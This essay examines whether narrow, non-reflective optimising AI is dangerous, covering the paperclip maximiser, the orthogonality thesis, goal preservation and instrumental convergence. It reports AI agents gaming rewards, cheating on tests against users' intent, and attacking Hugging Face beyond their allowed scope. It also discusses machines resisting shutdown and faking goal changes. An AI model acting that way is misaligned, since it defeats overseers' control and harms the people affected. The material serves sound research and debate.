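# Non-reflective optimising AI: whether it is a plausible danger, and whether capability races make it likely

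## What a non-reflective optimiser is

A non-reflective optimiser is a system that skilfully pursues a fixed, narrow objective and never considers whether that objective is worth pursuing. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss such systems mostly as a possible danger from advanced AI, although the idea also fits some ordinary software and, to some extent, some people and organisations. The usual worry is that a machine would destroy things or expand without limit because doing so increases the one quantity it is optimising. People disagree about whether such a machine could exist and whether rivalry between companies or states would help to bring it about.

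The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence (by which he meant an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers mean well but make a mistake in its goal system. The machine turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to alter its goal.

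The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, gives a description of what goes on inside such a machine, and it is surprisingly dull. The machine works on two questions of fact: how many paperclips would result from a given policy, and which policy has a high answer to that question. In symbols, it looks for

π* = arg max over π of E[number of paperclips | π]

where π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and E is the expected value. Nothing in the formula stands for "good" or "justified". If the machine rewrites its own code, it picks the new code by the same count. It never weighs human life against paperclips and comes down on the side of paperclips, because the value of human life does not enter the calculation.

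A small, real example of this occurred in a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route rather than by finishing the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The score took no account of fires, collisions or finishing the race, and the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

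### The terms

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or outputs because they score highly on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, in which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system does this. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that works, but the cap itself runs no search.

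Without a restriction like this, the word "optimiser" would be useless, because every system maximises some objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick has an objective if we count one that gives 1 when a system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

The learning algorithm that trained the boat was certainly an optimiser. The trained agent may have been one too, or it may have been a bundle of habits that the algorithm had selected for their score, which would put it closer to the bottle cap. The broader definition covers both possibilities, since in either case the boat circles because circling scored well. If someone moved the targets, an agent that searches could find a new route to its objective, even in circumstances its training never covered, while a bundle of habits might keep circling in the same place.

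A narrow objective gives weight to one thing, or very few things, and to nothing else. "Narrow" describes only the objective, so a system with a narrow objective can still have enormous general ability, as the paperclip maximiser does.

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues only as a means to a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so an intelligent agent will constantly revise its instrumental goals as it learns more, whatever its final goal is. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A narrow final goal can therefore produce behaviour that seems wide-ranging. Yudkowsky notes that a paperclip maximiser could do scientific research without curiosity and behave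 pleasantly without kindness, as long as it estimated that doing so would lead to more paperclips.

### Four things that people call reflection

The word "reflection" causes more trouble than "optimiser", because people use it for at least four capacities that can come apart.

A non-reflective optimiser cannot reflect on its ends, which means considering whether its final goal is worth having, with the possibility of changing it. It need not lack any other capacity. Bostrom lists situations in which an agent might change its final goal, for instance to make its promises credible to trading partners, or to free the memory used by a complicated goal that rarely makes a difference. The agent makes such a change as a means to its present goal, so it isn't reflecting on its ends. To reflect on an end, a system needs some standard other than that end. People usually have several. An ambitious man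 can wonder what his ambition is doing to his children, because he cares about both. Bostrom remarks that humans have so many competing drives and ideals that often no top goal can be identified. A system with exactly one objective has nothing else to judge it by, which is a reason to expect narrowness and lack of reflection to go together.

A self-model is a system's representation of itself as part of the world it acts on. Yudkowsky means something like this by "reflectivity" when he observes that the simplest formulas for goal-directed agents involve none. Those idealised agents cannot modify themselves, though they may create other agents. A system could have a very detailed self-model and still never question its goal. But self-models matter a great deal to whether a dangerous optimiser is feasible, because a machine that cannot represent its own hardware might wreck it or fail to notice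 that someone is about to switch it off.

Deliberation about means covers planning, checking a plan for faults and starting again with a better one. A non-reflective optimiser can do any amount of this without questioning its goal, just as a chess player can think about a move for forty minutes without considering whether to play chess.

Finally, a system is conscious if it has any experience. Bostrom mentions the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect with the caveat "if it has one", and his paperclip example doesn't depend on whether it does. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also treat the safety of AI systems and their moral status as separate questions. Whether a paperclip maximiser is conscious would matter a lot to how people ought to treat it, but would not affect how many factories it builds.

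### Testing the definition

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the heating on or off. It does not reflect on ends, but it does not compare alternatives by score either. The engineer who designed it made that comparison. Like the bottle cap, the thermostat falls outside the definition because it does not optimise.

A chess engine is a non-reflective optimiser. It searches through sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and plays whatever scores best, and no part of the program evaluates whether winning at chess is worthwhile. Such optimisers therefore already exist, and many people have one on their phone. Chess engines are harmless because their only options are moves on a board. Bostrom says that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, is smart only within one narrow domain.

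A typical computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, follows fixed instructions and optimises nothing, yet it can do real damage.

A person with a severe addiction may plan ingeniously to get the drug, and let work, money and friends go in the process. He may examine this goal every day and hate it, yet still act on it. From the outside, he can look the same as someone who never examines it. It therefore matters both whether a system evaluates its ends and whether that evaluation can affect its conduct.

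In a profit-seeking firm, the people who judge what the firm does may not be the people with the power to change it. Employees may have grave doubts about a product while budgets and bonuses reward whoever sells more of it. The owners and directors can also decide to change the firm's purpose. Bostrom denies that corporations are superintelligences, partly because they are not integrated enough to be single intellects, and this lack of integration also makes a firm a poor example of a pure optimiser. A firm resembles one more closely when the doubts of the people inside it cannot easily change what it does.

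The newest case is the language-model agent, a program in which a model trained on text chooses and carries out the steps of a task. Such an agent may reason at length about how to do a task without considering whether to do it, but some agents have recognised an objection to what they were doing and continued. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that systems cheating on its tests were aware that the cheating went against the user's intentions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. It found that the agents reasoned at length about getting a passing score, recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and went on with it.

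That looks more like the addict than the chess engine, but a large caveat is that a model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to what produces its behaviour. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology interprets the incident as goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and points to the heavy computation that went into a narrow goal. This interpretation is reasonable, but "narrow" is not quite right, because Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

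Systems can be non-reflective optimisers to different degrees. An objective can count one thing or five, and a system may never evaluate its ends, may do so without effect, or may do so only at certain moments. For example, a language model might refuse harmful requests when it first receives them, but never check again for harm two hundred steps into a task it has accepted. This model reflects on its ends, or at least does something that serves the same function, only at the start of the task.

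### The argument in five premises

The argument that non-reflective optimisers are a danger, and that races make the danger worse, has five premises:

1. A system can be highly competent without reflecting on its ends.
2. Competent pursuit of a narrow objective does great harm.
3. The system can function long enough to do that harm.
4. Someone builds such a system, or training produces one that nobody intended.
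5. Competition makes this more likely and weakens the checks that might have prevented it.

Premise 1 is closely related to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Both are about what is possible. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis implies nothing about what a human researcher would want to build, so one can accept premise 1 and still reject premise 4.

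Premise 2 is false as a universal claim, since the chess engine is a counterexample. It needs the added condition that the system can act on things people need. In its most ambitious form, it also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources.

Bostrom supported premise 4 by arguing that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This argument is somewhat persuasive if a programmer has to write the goal down, but less so if developers train a model on vast amounts of human text, which contains human values along with much else.

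The danger requires all of the first four premises to be true. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the probability of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. But they are not independent, because the skill that makes a system harmful also helps it to keep running, so the real probability could be well above 6 per cent. Premise 5 is not required, but it makes premise 4 more likely and, by weakening the checks, premise 3 as well. If premise 5 were false, the danger would be smaller but would remain, since a careless developer with no rivals could still build such a system.

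### Limited systems and superintelligence

Two very different outcomes would fit these premises. In one, a limited system does serious damage, say by disabling a hospital network's computers, before people stop it. In the other, a superintelligence remakes the world. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it from achieving its top goal. The premises require much more of the system in the second case. A limited system may need to function for only a few hours, whereas a superintelligence that converts the planet has to secure its own power supply and replace its own hardware, against all opposition, for as long as the work takes.

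*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues for taking limited systems seriously. Its main example is a malicious expert who uses a model with strong biological capabilities to develop a new weapon, without needing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks). The example shows that narrow capabilities can be deadly, but it is weaker evidence about non-reflective optimisers, because a human supplies the objective and the model is a tool. The article also claims that loss of control, unlike these risks, does depend on AGI. That looks too strong after the attack on Hugging Face, at least if a temporary loss of control counts. About 700 agents, by Wijk and colleagues' estimate, took part in an operation over several days that nobody had asked them to carry out.

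The evidence about limited systems comes from incidents, laboratory experiments and decades of experience with malicious software, all of which investigators can check. The case for a world-remaking superintelligence rests on philosophical arguments, mathematical models of idealised agents and extrapolations from current trends, and nobody has observed an instance. The burning boat is good evidence that a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted, but it is hardly any evidence that a machine could take over a planet. A refutation of the paperclip story would not weaken the evidence about limited systems.

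## Can a very capable system leave its goal unexamined?

The orthogonality thesis is the main reason to doubt that a very capable machine would eventually reject a foolish goal. It is easy to accept that a chess engine never evaluates whether winning at chess is worthwhile. It is harder to believe this of a machine that could also run a company, write novels and argue competently about ethics, and many people expect such a machine to realise sooner or later that covering the planet with paperclip factories is foolish.

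Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where each point stands for an agent with a particular level of intelligence and a particular goal. He claimed that almost every such agent is possible. He allowed for a few exceptions, since a very unintelligent system may not have the memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

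Bostrom's thesis is easier to accept once one remembers that by "intelligence" he meant only skills such as prediction and planning. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares in the ordinary way about his future pains and pleasures, except any that fall on a future Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man might still be excellent at prediction and planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

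### Stronger and weaker versions

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) separate a strong form from a weak one in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Under the strong form, almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment, while under the weak form, each pairing is possible in at least one environment. A machine with powerful rivals may do badly unless it changes its goal. Such a machine is a counterexample only to the strong form, because it could have kept its goal if it had been alone.

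In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a more careful version. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't remain efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Nor can an agent function if it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex, and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. For agents that people could build, he makes the still weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their possible final goals extremely little.

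Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so it shows at most that nothing in the mathematics of goal-seeking favours one goal over another. Armstrong then imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources designing a machine that could exist in our world and would serve some goal G. If the designer succeeds, a capable machine with goal G is possible, even though the designer itself is not. Someone who denies the thesis has to hold that for some G the designer must fail, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong desire to build the machine must fail too. The million-year society makes the denial sound far-fetched, but Armstrong assumes part of what he sets out to prove, because the two sides disagree about whether the designer could succeed.

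His argument about oracles is stronger. An oracle here is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone attaches one to a machine of human ability that has goal G, the machine can describe its options, learn what each would lead to and take whichever does most for G. The pair then acts as a superintelligence with goal G. A critic who rejects this has to claim that nobody can build an oracle, or that an oracle would refuse to answer, or answer falsely, when its user had a bad goal. An oracle that refused or answered falsely for that reason would have to care about how its answers were used, and it isn't obvious why accuracy alone would make it care.

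These arguments concern what can exist, not what people are likely to build. Armstrong concludes only that designers cannot count on intelligence to supply good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one reading but attack how people use it. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction from two premises. The first, which we can call the control premise, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. If a machine is beyond control and could have any goal, it might have one that is fatal to us.

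In the control premise, a superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only instrumental, a skill at finding means to a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but an argument is invalid if it changes the meaning of a word between premises.

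The argument works only if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, so Müller and Cannon try both meanings. Suppose it means general intelligence in both premises. Humans reflect on their goals, revise them and sometimes act on the revision. Even a person raised to live for counting grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life. A machine that outdoes humans in every domain ought to be able to do this too, and anyone who says it would keep its goal regardless needs a new argument.

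Intelligence could also be read as instrumental in both premises. Superhuman instrumental intelligence already exists in programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and these programs are not dangerous. AlphaGo takes into account only the stones on the board. To become dangerous, it would also have to consider its electricity supply, its opponent's psychology and the people who can switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the frame, where a frame is roughly the set of things that count as relevant to a problem. They regard the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as an important feature of general intelligence, so a machine that can do it no longer looks purely instrumental.

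Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary successor to AlphaGo. People who worry about such a machine suppose it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they also suppose it never realises that some things are more important than its winning at Go, or that stabbing a human hurts, which is a reason not to do it. Müller and Cannon find the line between these thoughts arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant would stop before working out that reflecting on its goal is relevant.

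This is a fair challenge, because stories about dangerous machines do tend to broaden what the machine considers only as far as the plot requires. But a machine that goes from considering stones to considering electricity has enlarged its set of means, and it still judges all of them by the number of games it will win. "Some things are more important than winning" is a claim about ends. The machine cannot reach it just by searching more widely, because it has only one way of ranking whatever it finds.

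Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general's frame is far wider than the soldier's, but everything she does in the example serves victory, and she never considers whether the war is just. A general like that is a formidable non-reflective optimiser. Müller and Cannon also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, and this example supports them better. The adult does judge the game by something other than winning, but he does so because he cared about the child's enjoyment from the start.

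Near the end of their paper, Müller and Cannon concede that if the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the main problem is highly capable instrumental AI that could do significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. Their objection is therefore no reason to worry less about a limited system that disables a hospital network.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

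Müller and Cannon list four reasons why a general intelligence might stick to a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, or be able to but never do so. It might reflect but never revise the goal, or revise it but still not act accordingly. They think the human record counts against all four. Häggström (2021), a mathematician and one of Miller's co-authors, considers each case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and reaches a different conclusion.

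Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could not be unable to reflect, since by definition it matches humans at everything, including reflection. He also rules out a machine that revises its goal but does not act on the revision, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. This definition obscures the possibility that a system might produce an excellent critique of what it is doing and carry on, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face appear to have done. Under his definition those agents never revised their goal, although in ordinary language they reflected and it made no difference.

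Häggström leaves open whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal at all. People find it useful to step back from their lives now and then, and they seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent being would do it even more. He admits that this is wild extrapolation and that the answer may depend on the machine's design. His main claim is that a machine that did reflect on its final goal would rarely or never revise that goal.

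The remaining objection is that the list of permitted thoughts is arbitrary. Häggström answers it by distinguishing between considering a proposition and concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider any proposition that a human can, including that killing all humans has negative utility, without having to accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. For an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, he argues, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, then killing everyone has zero utility and the proposition is false.

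The reply depends on what "bad" means. Müller and Cannon presumably meant that killing everyone is bad, not that it is bad for Go. Häggström recognises this and tries other meanings. The machine could discover that killing everyone would violate more of the Ten Commandments, or that it would lower the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. It could accept either as a fact, but it would still need a reason to care. So the disagreement about which thoughts a machine can have becomes one about what can motivate it.

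Häggström is less convincing about people. He suggests that they are flexible about their goals because they lack clear insight into what they want. He offers the addict who robs his old mother to buy heroin as one of the closest human approximations to a machine's steadfastness. But an addict who hates his craving has conflicting ends, so he is a poor guide to how a mind with a single end would behave.

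### Judging a new goal by the old one

A machine that can reflect on its goal may still have a reason to keep it. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its only criterion for deciding is the number of paperclips. It compares how many it can expect if it keeps its goal with how many it can expect if it switches. A machine devoted to ecosystems will usually make fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

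We can write this as an inequality. Let U be the agent's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it, and let V be some alternative. The agent replaces U with V only if

E[U | adopt V] > E[U | keep U]

where E is again the expected value. Both sides measure outcomes by U, and the value of those outcomes according to V appears nowhere. The machine may therefore understand perfectly well why a conservationist would welcome the change and still have no reason to make it.

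Bostrom considers this kind of goal preservation even more fundamental than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as whatever survives still has the goal.

The reasoning assumes that one goal governs all of the agent's choices, including choices about goals. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors challenged this by asking Häggström why so intelligent a machine couldn't set paperclips aside and apply some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier. In his paper, he admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

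The circularity is a real weakness. If we may redescribe anything a machine does as its goal, no observation can count against goal preservation, which is the same problem we had with Hubinger and colleagues' brick. To make a testable claim, we have to identify the goal independently of what the machine does later. An engineer can do this by reading the program if it contains an explicit utility function, but it is much harder with a trained neural network.

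People do change their final goals. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value it for its own sake, though she may not like children when she decides. He suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want a role in life that brings the change. He adds that some people change their goals to make them more consistent. An agent with one simple goal has none of these reasons to change it.

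In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung suggests that the human counterpart of a machine's final goal may be a basic drive, like the drive for food or oxygen, which people don't revise however long they think about it. But a hunger striker overrides the drive for food because she also cares about something else.

### When changing the goal pays

The same inequality allows for exceptions, because the machine will give up its goal if doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, devoted to preserving ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. If the maximiser refuses to change its goal, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The second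 option yields more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

The captor in this story is sincere, but a real machine would have to allow for a bluff. Suppose the maximiser expects to make K paperclips if nobody interferes, and assigns probability q to the captor keeping its word. If the captor is bluffing, a machine that gives in gets no paperclips. Giving in is therefore worth q × 10¹⁷ paperclips, and refusing is worth (1 − q) × K. If K is also 10¹⁷, the machine gives in whenever q is above one half. If K is a thousand times larger, it gives in only when q is above about 99.9 per cent. The more a machine expects to achieve alone, the harder it is to bribe or frighten it into a new goal.

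In one of the gentler cases Miller and colleagues discuss, a machine promises a woman, Alice, a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward is no longer in the machine's interest, so it won't. Alice can foresee this and is mean instead, which leaves the machine worse off. If the machine could change its goal so that breaking a promise counted heavily against it, and show Alice the change, she would believe the promise. A paperclip maximiser could therefore end up with more paperclips if it changed its goal to include keeping its promises.

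Some of these changes do not make a machine nicer. Miller and colleagues also describe two agents that must split 100 dollars and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would find anything less than 80 dollars unbearable, and can prove this to the other, will probably get its 80 dollars, but if both agents are like this, they will get nothing.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that account for most cases of this kind. The machine must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly. The last condition is a serious obstacle. They point out that the machine would do even better by only pretending to change, or by hiding code that later restored the old goal, and that the other agents would know this and look for proof.

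Whether a machine keeps its goal therefore depends largely on how much competition it faces. In their view, a machine far more powerful than everyone else would keep its goal, while one that faced a few powerful agents would probably modify it somewhat. Machines in extreme competition would give up almost everything except survival, which is one version of the claim that selection removes petty goals.

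A machine can end up opposing its original goal through a series of changes, each an improvement by the standard it had at the time. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and make it binding by each giving equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, vast numbers of thumbtacks and no paperclips are better than a war, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. To prevent this, it should have combined its first change with a lasting aversion to any further change that was bad for paperclips.

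None of this is reflection on ends, and nothing in the calculation favours goals that are good for people. But the exceptions cast doubt on the idea that a narrow goal always stays narrow. A machine that depends on humans has some reason to adopt human concerns if they can inspect its goal, and some reason to pretend it has adopted them if they cannot.

### Would moral truths make a difference?

If there are objective moral truths, the machine might discover them and acquire a better standard than its own goal. For this to happen, Häggström says, an objectively true morality would have to exist, as moral realists believe, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn what it is. Knowing it would then have to compel the agent to act on it, which is a strong form of moral internalism. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and grants that, if it holds,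 most of his case for goal preservation fails.

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a paperclip maximiser could learn every moral truth without its motives changing. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, or be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom doesn't show that any of these is likely, but the thesis only requires that one be possible.

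Dung argues that internalism would not protect us even in its strong form, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. They deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" merely to report what other people call right. They can likewise accept that a superintelligence could declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and conclude only that its moral judgement was not sincere.

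He is right that a rule about when to call something a moral judgement cannot change what a machine does. A moral realist might reply that fully understanding morality, as opposed to writing well about it, is a cognitive achievement, so a machine without it would not surpass humans in every domain. Bostrom anticipated a similar reply and noted that an agent could lack some faculty needed for a full grasp of morality and still be impeccable at planning. Such an agent would not count as superintelligent under the realist's definition, but it would be no less dangerous.

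Specialists disagree about the components of the Tall Order. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited by Dung, about 65 per cent of metaethicists (philosophers who study what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists believe only that moral judgements motivate people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

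Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but thinks the chance that it is true should lower one's estimate of the risk, though not to zero. For example, someone who gives the Tall Order a 30 per cent chance of being true, and puts the risk at zero if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false, should put the overall risk at 7 per cent. The risk may be higher than that, because the true morality might not favour humans. If pleasure were the only good, he notes, a machine that had to obey morality might convert all available matter, including our brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram.

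### Learning facts and learning values

The philosopher Peter Railton's objection is more promising because it concerns how minds become intelligent. In a 2020 paper that Dung summarises, Railton suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond properly to the non-moral features of the world depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, responsiveness to ethics could be a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of their other abilities. Capable and amoral machines would then be much rarer than the orthogonality thesis leads people to expect, though his view is strictly compatible with the thesis because he doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral.

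Dung objects that moral understanding is not moral motivation. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at saying what one ought to do and at writing ethics papers, yet be motivated only by paperclips. The distinction is sound, but it may not answer Railton, who writes about being responsive to ethically relevant features, which sounds like more than being able to list them. If children learn what cruelty is partly by minding it, understanding and motivation could arrive together in practice, even though philosophers can separate them in theory.

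Whether this would also happen in a machine is an empirical question, and Dung comes close to saying so. He thinks that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to show that having or learning certain abilities requires particular final goals. He doubts this because, in reinforcement learning, engineers can choose almost any reward that isn't too rare and train a system to become excellent at getting it. The boat that circled in the lagoon, for example, became very good at collecting meaningless points.

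This supports Dung less than it seems to. He treats the reward as the system's final goal, but Hubinger and colleagues think a trained system's objective can differ from the one that training rewards. Hitting targets in a lagoon doesn't require ethics, so such examples cannot test Railton's idea. Dung also leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

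### The argument from evolution

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the bolder claim that no real-world intelligence can keep its knowledge apart from its values. He begins with organisms, which have to keep themselves going. Natural selection has given them internal mechanisms that steer them away from mistakes before those mistakes kill them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Knowledge and values evolved together to serve survival, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Even eyesight favours dangers and opportunities over neutral background.

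Heylighen thinks that artificial intelligence, like animals, needs values to narrow its options because of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate them all. Animals can decide because their values filter out most of the possibilities in advance. Heylighen says large language models can do the same because they absorb human values as well as knowledge from the texts they learn from. In his view, such a model would never suggest feeding people into the factory if someone asked it for a system that maximised paperclip production. He argues that a machine that judged everything by paperclips alone would lack this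 filter, so it would again face more possibilities than it could evaluate.

Heylighen's chess example works against his argument, because chess engines do not examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. They discard most lines early, estimate the value of the positions they reach, and beat the best human players while pursuing a single objective. Heylighen says that such shortcuts depend on the particular problem, whereas an agent in the open world needs a general sense of what is relevant. That may be so, but a paperclip maximiser only needs a sense of what is relevant to paperclips. It could learn from experience that steel prices usually matter and that sunspots usually don't. The frame problem is a reason to expect such a system to have some filter for relevance, but it doesn't suggest that the filter would be kind. Heylighen himself says that natural selection also promotes selfishness and a drive to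 dominate.

A maximiser also does not have to be perfect to be effective. Heylighen lists possible obstacles to paperclip production, from termites to meteorites, and concludes that no agent could plan for all of them. But companies manage to produce paperclips in large numbers without planning for every obstacle.

Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about language models, since they learn from texts in which people mostly condemn murder. But he goes too far in putting the probability of the human-flesh proposal at zero. Elsewhere in the paper, he allows that a model might try to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had presumably absorbed human values from similar text, but they attacked anyway. A model can evidently contain a lot of knowledge about values without being governed by it, and experiments are needed to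 find out how far training closes this gap.

### What each side still has to show

Given what Müller and Cannon concede, the two sides mostly agree about limited systems. Their dispute is about systems general enough to escape human control.

Those who expect such a system to abandon a bad goal need to show that becoming generally capable, by methods developers are likely to use, gives it a further end that can overrule the original one. They also need to show that the outcome is good for people. It isn't enough that the system could think about ethics, or that humans, who have many ends, revise their goals. Researchers could test Railton's suggestion by trying to train systems that are broadly capable but indifferent to ethics, and seeing whether their other abilities suffer.

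Those who expect a bad goal to last need to show more than that this is possible. AIXI and the paperclip maximiser keep their goals because their inventors defined them that way. The systems people build may not have a single final goal that governs everything else, and without one the argument for goal preservation does not apply. A system with many loosely connected goals might reflect a good deal and still drift in directions that neither it nor anyone else predicted.

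Häggström suggests thinking of a system's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the system revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, it can settle only at the true morality. The truth may lie in between, with a moderate number of places where the point can settle. Developers would then have to find out which of these are good for people and start the system close enough to one of those. The goal might also never settle, in which case a good starting point would guarantee little.

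## When a narrow goal leads to unbounded expansion

A machine that never gives up its goal may still be harmless, because some goals can be achieved quickly and leave nothing more to do. The argument that a paperclip goal would lead to a planet covered in factories relies on instrumental convergence, meaning that survival and resources are useful for very different goals.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to rewrite its own software, because a better algorithm would improve all its future games. More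 space, time, energy and matter would help it too, and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. Omohundro predicted that, without very careful design, such a robot would break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

Bostrom has a similar list: survival, keeping the same goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. (Goal preservation is disputed, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require it.) He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with all sorts of aims file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it. An agent also loses its reason to pursue these means when they stop being useful. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests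 part of its own brain.

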